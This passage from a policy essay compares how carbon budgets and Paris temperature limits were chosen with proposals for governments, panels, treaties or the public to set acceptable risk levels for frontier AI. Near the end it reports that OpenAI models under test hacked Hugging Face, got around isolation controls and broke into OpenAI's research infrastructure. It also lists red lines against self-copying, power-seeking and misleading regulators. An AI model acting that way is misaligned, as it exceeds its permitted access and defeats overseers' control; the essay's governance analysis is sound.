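| 17% | 900 | 340 | 8.1 |
| 33% | 650 | 210 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 500 | 130 | 3.1 |
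| 67% | 400 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 83% | 300 | 30 | 0.7 |

The calculation for the 50% budget starts with human-caused warming of 1.24°C, the average for 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C before the 1.5°C limit. Methane and other pollutants will probably use up 0.10°C of this. At the central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the remaining 0.16°C allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost account for another 7 billion, which leaves about 140 billion. The published figure is 130 billion, presumably because the inputs given here are rounded.

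The 50% budget fell by about 370 billion tonnes in six years. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of that. Most of the rest came from a revised estimate of how much warming will appear as countries clean up the air pollution that now hides it. Revisions can also offset emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the 50% figure stayed at 130 billion tonnes after another year of emissions because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected.

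Forster and colleagues calculated that emitting 480 billion tonnes from 2026 would leave a 10% chance of staying below 1.5°C and a 90% chance of staying below 1.9°C. Using the same science, one government could call these emissions a plan for 1.5°C and another could call them a plan for 1.9°C.

The percentages cover only the uncertainty in how the Earth immediately responds to CO2. Success or failure in cutting other gases could raise or lower a budget by around 200 billion tonnes, more than the whole 50% budget for 1.5°C. When Forster and colleagues included further uncertainties, some of the budgets for a high chance of staying within the limit became negative, meaning that people would have to remove CO2 from the air to bring the temperature back down to the limit.

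### Who chooses the percentage

In practice, report writers choose the required probability of staying within the temperature limit. The IPCC lists several probabilities and recommends none. But when it sorts scenarios into groups, it requires a more than 67% chance of limiting warming to 2°C and a more than 50% chance for 1.5°C, and many analysts use the same figures. The IPCC also describes outcomes as "likely" when their probability is at least roughly two-thirds. Analysts thus commonly use a convention for describing evidence to answer how much risk of failure governments should accept.

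The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares national pledges with the Paris Agreement's temperature goal every year. In October 2026, it changed the scenario it uses as a benchmark. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints UNEP's explanation. The new scenario has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, which UNEP considers consistent with the treaty. The change reduces the calculated shortfall in pledges for 2035 from 25 billion to 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year.

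UNEP published both figures and had a good reason for the change, since the old scenario assumed cuts that should have begun in 2020. But the shortfall shrank by a third because UNEP selected a different path, with a different peak, and no government made any new promise. Article 2 doesn't specify whether warming may exceed 1.5°C and then fall back, or how long that may take.

Public statements of a carbon budget often omit the probability of staying within the temperature limit. The IGCC summary of the work by Forster and colleagues calls 130 billion tonnes a "central estimate", and few readers will realise that this means an even chance of exceeding the limit. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), an announcement by an international group of researchers, puts the budget at 150 billion tonnes and describes this as the amount people can emit before warming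 reaches 1.5°C, as though that amount were known.

The chosen probability can also affect court rulings. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court assessed the national climate law using a carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes calculated by the government's environmental advisers. The advisers had based it on a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C, their own interpretation of "well below 2°C". The court considered the budget too uncertain to hold the legislature to the exact figure, but relied on it in ruling that the law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Parliament then moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, but was not asked to vote on the 67%.

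### The court's opinion on 1.5°C

Article 2 leaves some doubt about which of its two temperatures governments must aim for. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, addressed this in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, the case grew out of a campaign led by 27 students. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, took up the campaign and persuaded the UN General Assembly to request the opinion. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) describes record participation by states and international organisations in the two-year process.

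The 15 judges unanimously held that 1.5°C is the "primary temperature goal" under the treaty and that states must make "adequate contributions" to achieving it. They relied on decisions governments had made at climate conferences since 2015, which increasingly emphasized 1.5°C. Governments had therefore tightened their own limit without amending the treaty. According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, the court also noted that even 1.5°C is not considered safe.

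The opinion itself does not bind governments, though national courts can draw on it. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* interprets it as determining that the 1.5°C target is legally binding. That is accurate if it means that states must make serious efforts consistent with the goal, but too strong if it means that a state breaks the law whenever the world passes 1.5°C, because no state controls the global temperature. Whether a state's contribution is adequate also depends on the required probability of meeting the target, which the court did not specify.

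### Warming and pledges in 2026

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C a decade, according to Forster and colleagues. At that rate it will reach 1.5°C around 2030. The global temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but UNEP cautions against reading much into a single year, and scientists judge the Paris limit by averages over decades.

UNEP now calls a longer breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The new benchmark is a 45% cut. Argus Media reports that UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, still regards 1.5°C as the goal but said the world must now approach it "from above".

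*Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent analysts at Climate Action Tracker, projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. If governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the central figure would be 2.6°C. If they also kept every longer-term promise they have announced, it would be 1.9°C, which is still above the goal that the court called primary.

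The people who campaigned for that goal will suffer much of the harm. Health Policy Watch quotes a September 2026 UNEP report on low-lying island states as warning that "the collapse of habitability has already begun". The report forecasts that the 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise projected by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific.

### The charge that the limit was arbitrary

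In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, Pielke treats 2°C as an "anchoring device", a number that holds a political agreement together. He takes the term from researchers in the 1990s who argued that such a number sometimes has to be detached from its scientific basis. Otherwise, opponents could reopen the whole agreement each time the science changed.

The history supports much of this. Nordhaus made his remark in passing, the German advisers added a round half degree, and leaders in Copenhagen then called the result scientific. Nordhaus later weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, and the best path in his model reached about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. But in 2020 other economists updated the model's climate science and damage estimates, gave more weight to future generations, and got a result below 2°C. Cost-benefit analysis still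 requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much a death or a lost reef in 2100 counts today.

Defenders can also reply that risk rises gradually with temperature, so any single limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but negotiators still need one to judge whether national pledges add up to enough. The number also had some connection to evidence, since governments questioned experts about it for two years and then adopted a stricter goal. The criticism is most persuasive against the claim that science had shown 2°C to be safe, which the expert review rejected in 2015.

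### A limit without enforcement

The other criticism is that governments ratified a limit and then failed to keep to it. Each country must submit a new pledge every five years, but it decides what to pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The committee that oversees compliance is, in the treaty's words, "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Climate Action Tracker finds that overall progress has essentially stalled for five years, with gains in some countries offset by setbacks in others.

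A country can also leave the Paris Agreement on a year's notice. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement without a Senate vote, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again, effective January 2026. Eos reported that the second withdrawal was expected to cancel 0.1°C of the projected improvement.

UNEP answers the criticism by pointing to the change in its projections. Pledges in 2015 implied 3 to 3.5°C of warming, and UNEP credits the agreement with lowering this by about 1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports 2.6°C for current pledges, which makes the fall 0.4 to 0.9°C. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the November 2026 climate conference, claimed a larger improvement, from more than 4°C. This comparison overstates governments' progress, because the higher figure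 came from "some projections" made before the agreement, while the 2.6°C assumes that governments carry out their pledges in full.

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasts. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and many governments adopted or justified these policies with the Paris goals in mind. The agreement probably lowered the risk, though nobody can say by how much, and the risk remains well above the level governments approved.

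Stronger enforcement might have produced a treaty with fewer members. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, with penalties for missing them. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. The negotiators in Paris gave up penalties, and almost every country joined, including China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto.

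Consensus also limits what governments can do once they see that they are missing the goal. The draft for the November conference in Antalya expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses. Under the consensus rule, small island states and major emitters have the same power to block a decision, so a major emitter can block what the islands need. Governments also discussed how they take decisions in these talks but did not agree, and they will return to the issue at their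 next conference.

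## Proposals to take the decision away from developers

Governments chose the climate limit themselves, even if they have not kept to it, but they have mostly let AI companies choose their own risk tolerance. By late 2026, legislators, campaigners and some of the companies wanted that to change. An outside body could take the whole decision away from developers by setting the tolerance itself. It could also take a smaller role, either judging whether a developer's own tolerance is good enough or only checking that the developer keeps its promises.

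### Legislatures and regulators

The most drastic proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban sets the risk tolerance at zero, as the Delaney Clause did for additives that cause cancer. Regulators could apply the Delaney Clause by feeding an additive to rats, but there is no such test for superintelligence, so whoever decided when a model counted as superintelligent would be choosing much of the risk tolerance.

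*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes that federal agencies define the hazards instead of developers. Within six months, the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners working inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, would check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

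A hazard scale implies a risk tolerance even if nobody states it. In the invented example, a model that doubles attackers' chance of success adds 100 expected deaths a year without safeguards, and one that makes success five times as likely adds 400. If the agencies put both models at the same level and required safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, they would accept 10 added deaths a year from the first and 40 from the second. Public officials would at least have made that choice, but outsiders could dispute it only if the agencies published the estimates behind each level.

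The paper bases the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Developers often can't tell which level a model has reached, as Anthropic found with Opus 4, whereas a laboratory usually knows which germ it has. The agencies would therefore also have to decide how to treat doubtful cases.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would set the safety standards and keep authority over "consequential decisions". They would also limit AI systems that do AI research, and tighten those limits as the systems became more capable and needed less human direction. If some other capability became too consequential for one company to control, officials could start by demanding information and tests, and go as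 far as restricting access to computing power.

Microsoft would let governments set a risk tolerance, but its executive summary doesn't specify a level or a procedure for choosing one. It asks for "an important, evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

Amodei outlined five principles for legislation when he announced Anthropic's training delay. The first three would mainly help outsiders check what a developer does. They would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps. Of the other two, one would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the other would pace frontier development as a whole. Whoever sets a speed limit has to judge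 how fast is too fast, although the limit itself is not a risk tolerance.

Anthropic has also proposed a bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, it would apply only when 50 lives or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and the Commerce Department would in practice be the only agency that could stop a model. On that description, the two figures determine which harms count, as they do in California's SB 53, but do not set how likely those harms are allowed to be.

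Several bills in Congress would have someone other than the developer judge each developer's safety arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would make the largest developers hire independent verifiers licensed by a federal official. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Whoever defines "acceptable" would in effect set the risk tolerance. If federal officials don't define it, each verifier will have to, and a developer could choose a lenient one.

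The other bills rely more on public officials:

- Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, under which a developer could not deploy an advanced model without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme.
- The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and enable testing before public release. It defines frontier models by their performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, and it counts what a model could do after modification.
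- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care could revive something like the ban on unreasonable risk that New York removed from its RAISE Act, with courts deciding how much care was enough.

| Proposal | Who would judge the risk | What they would do about the tolerance |
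|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Congress | Set it at zero for superintelligence |
| Unsigned framework | Federal agencies | Set it indirectly, through the safeguards for each hazard level |
| Microsoft | Governments | Set standards and limits, at a level still to be chosen |
| Senate draft | Federal government | Reject models it considers unsafe |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Judge whether the developer's arrangements are acceptable |
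| Amodei's first three principles | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Check the developer's assessments and conduct |

Supporters of federal rules disagree about whether those rules should replace state laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law would help only if it overrode state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The Senate draft would override state rules.

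In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies instead asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and to leave states free to add stricter ones. It would be hard for a company to build one model to fifty standards, but if only a federal body may set the tolerance and it sets it too high, people can't get a stricter limit from their state.

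### Panels of experts and civil society

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), the Berkeley researchers who proposed the 25-point cut-off for biological uplift, argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that "a broad subset of society", including government, academia and civil society, must determine risk thresholds and oversee them. They don't count industry initiatives as independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all the funding for these initiatives.

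Their example was Google, which reported in 2025 that a model had passed its early warning level for cyberattacks and might soon reach the critical level. They welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want government AI safety institutes, which mostly evaluate models, to also help set the thresholds.

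AI specialists broadly share this preference. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to take a survey in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants came in fairly similar numbers from universities, governments, companies and civil society, and nearly a third lived in the United States. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

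| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |

The statement closest to current practice, in which companies set their own thresholds, got the lowest rating in the survey. Regulators acting alone, whom Koessler and colleagues considered the most legitimate choice, also got a negative rating. It is easier to agree that everyone should be on a panel than to agree on its rules, and the panel statement did not specify who would choose the members or what would happen if they disagreed. A panel that gave developers a veto would be very different from one that only let them advise.

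The specialists had no favourite method for choosing the level. They weakly supported expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in daily life, which is close to how HSE used dangerous jobs and road deaths. They agreed that risks above some level should be unacceptable (1.25). They also largely supported HSE's rule that, below that level, a company must add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

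The typical survey respondent wanted a limit on acceptable risk but was undecided about whether exceeding it should strictly rule out deployment. The average response to that question was exactly 0.00, mainly because participants thought risk estimates were too unreliable.

Company employees were less supportive than others of some forms of outside control. On average, they rated notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold at 0.50, while other participants rated it at 1.33. They were also slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08, against 0.70 for the others), which would tie a company's tests to a stated tolerance. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so the averages for company employees come from few people.

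Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they were. One of the 45 people who took part in their open consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

### Agreements between states

A national panel or regulator can't set limits for other countries, so some proposals start with governments acting together. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists in a group called the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. No AI system should:

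- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its power unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. The red line on weapons is therefore stricter than any leading developer's policy. Anthropic already releases models that it treats as able to help people with basic training make biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to prevent such misuse. A treaty that applied this line literally might prohibit those models.

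Scientists can propose such lines, but governments would have to adopt them and agree on what terms like "substantially" and "unduly" mean. Each term needs a cut-off that an evaluation can measure. Without a common test, countries could sign the same text but accept different levels of risk, as they can with carbon budgets.

Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks would show governments more of the risk that developers accept on everyone's behalf, but the four subjects do not include a limit on that risk. The compact could set one without requiring any government to accept a new principle, because 27 nations agreed in Seoul in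 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds.

Microsoft's international proposals are also mainly about checking. The company wants governments to make their tests compatible, recognise each other's results and prepare together for severe incidents. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he praised the White House for steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries. A hotline helps after an incident and doesn't require the two governments to agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable.

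### Asking the public

The specialists in the survey thought the public should have some say in setting thresholds, but they rated its input at 0.66, compared with 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks and 1.43 for academic and research institutions. For a risk such as an engineered epidemic, the people most affected are nearly the same group as the public.

To measure how much AI risk people would accept, a survey would have to describe the catastrophe, its probability and what people would get in return. Polls on whether people worry about AI don't measure this, because someone can be very worried about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and still accept it for new medicines, while someone who rarely thinks about AI might refuse any added risk. As in the patient-preference studies of Crohn's disease, researchers could ask each person to choose between two options. One might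 offer rapid medical progress with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and the other slower progress with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the same attack. Researchers could then use the answers to estimate a maximum acceptable risk, as they do for drugs.

Unlike patients choosing a drug, people can't each have the level of risk they prefer, so somebody would still have to combine their answers. Suppose five people would accept yearly risks of zero, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 450, mostly because of the person with the highest tolerance. The median is 1 in 10,000, about 22 times stricter than the average. If everyone had a veto, the limit would be zero.

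A citizens' assembly could also recommend a risk tolerance. Organisers choose residents by lottery so that they roughly reflect the population, and the members hear from experts on different sides and discuss the question before making recommendations. An assembly normally has no power to adopt what it recommends, so a legislature or a referendum would need to ratify its figure. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the following year.

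### What other industries can lend

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argue for treating AI like older dangerous technologies. Their starting point is that advanced AI could cause large, irreversible harm that is hard to predict and could cross borders. They compare AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, they find, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk after weighing it against the benefits, companies have to show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check that they do. Every company of the same kind in a country follows the same rules.

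AI developers, by contrast, watch for a "loosely defined state or condition" and may follow it with a response that is just as loosely defined. Behrens and Özcan add that other industries often got their limits late. For example, the United States passed its law on the safety of federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Behrens and Özcan want governments to set limits for AI before a comparable disaster.

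Behrens and Özcan overstate how far regulators rely on fixed numbers. For example, they write that the NRC requires American operators to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. But the NRC's 1986 safety goals contained no such limit and were not meant to decide individual licences. The FDA has no general limit on deaths. They also note that Britain's nuclear regulator judges each plant individually and gives numbers a smaller role. The four industries are more alike in who has the authority to judge acceptable risk than in how they express it.

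Behrens and Özcan concede that no other sector resembles AI in all its key features. Some participants in the OECD survey warned that AI's technical complexity and uncertainty make other industries' standards insufficient. On average, participants shared this concern (0.82) but also somewhat supported basing AI limits on those standards.

The critics are right that a numerical risk level for AI can't simply be copied from a reactor. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but the gravest AI risks depend on people who choose to attack or on models whose behaviour their developers can't fully predict. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals for a similar reason. A public body would therefore have to justify a level for AI afresh, but that doesn't make a company a better judge of how much risk other people should bear.

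### Expertise, evidence and speed

Governments may not be ready to take over this decision. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules objected that its main requirements depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". For instance, nobody has settled how to measure loss of control, and there is no established body of certified assessors. The reviewers expect all this to take years to build. An article excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a similar problem with the government's classified tests of hacking ability, where nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch errors. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside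 assessors.

That remedy would help with measurement, where the lack of expertise matters most, because a regulator that can't test a model can't tell whether it meets a limit. But choosing the limit calls for a different kind of judgement. The objection is more damaging to the unsigned framework's six-month deadline. Federal agencies could probably agree on a rough scale in that time, but the NRC took about six years to get from its advisers' trial goals to a final policy, for a technology that American regulators had overseen for decades.

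The risk of something that has never happened is also hard to estimate. If the yearly risk is constant, five years without an AI catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 45%. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Nuclear engineers estimated the chance of a severe accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to come first. There are now some smaller AI failures to study. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that hacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards for a test, and they also got around isolation controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Regulators could learn how often such controls fail if companies had to report every case. The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, and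 three of its four definitions of a critical incident don't require harm to have occurred, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Even with such reports, the estimates would be rough. But developers release models despite the same uncertainty, and poor evidence is a reason for a wide safety margin no matter who makes the decision.

Rules may also fall behind the models. OpenAI proposes starting with safeguards that already have consensus, then strengthening the rules with experience and as capabilities develop. Microsoft wants legislatures to give governments graduated powers in advance, so that officials don't have to wait for a new law in an emergency. Both approaches suit tests and safeguards, which change quickly, but the acceptable chance of mass death has less reason to change with each model. The danger with a fixed tolerance is that it may stay in force too long.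 The Delaney Clause still bound the FDA more than sixty years after it was enacted, when many people thought it too strict. A law could guard against this by requiring the regulator to review the tolerance every two years, as the EU's AI Office must do with its Code of Practice.

### Capture, borders and majorities

Companies could also gain influence over whoever regulates them. Microsoft wants governments to build on emerging industry standards and draw on companies' expertise "from the start", with governments keeping the final authority. This is practical because the companies know the most, but it lets them write the first draft of the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier hired by a developer would have a reason to keep its client happy. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent, which might expose a problem, but Congress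 would still have to act on it.

A captured regulator might set much the same tolerance as the companies would. That would be worse than the present arrangement in one respect, because the company's preferred level would have the government's approval, and if federal law also overrode state law, nobody else could impose a stricter one. Newman and colleagues' broader panels would be harder to capture, at least if the developers didn't pay for them. Publishing the tolerance and the reasons for it would help under any arrangement, because outsiders could see whose argument had prevailed.

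National limits would not bind foreign developers. Biometric Update reports the White House's warning that heavy regulation could slow American innovation and weaken the country against China. If foreign developers accepted more risk, Americans could bear the burden of the rules and still face much of the danger. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are all American, so one country's law would reach many of the leading developers. It would also weaken each company's excuse that its nearest rivals would continue if it stopped. A national limit can cap the risk those companies add, though not the total, and it gives the government something to offer in negotiations with other countries.

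The objection to asking the public is that people are bad at judging rare disasters. Some participants in the OECD survey doubted that the public, including those most at risk, had enough technical knowledge to contribute much. The patients who considered natalizumab greatly overestimated their risk of a brain infection. If the public overestimated AI risk as much, it might reject a model whose benefits it would have wanted. People who had never seen an AI disaster might instead accept far too much risk.

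Experts also make mistakes about rare events, as the early estimate for natalizumab showed. More importantly, the public need not estimate the probability. Specialists could estimate how likely an attack is and state their uncertainty, and an assembly or a legislature could decide what likelihood would be too high. People can make a considered decision about that without knowing how to test a model, if somebody explains what a 1 in 1,000 chance means and what they would give up to reduce it.
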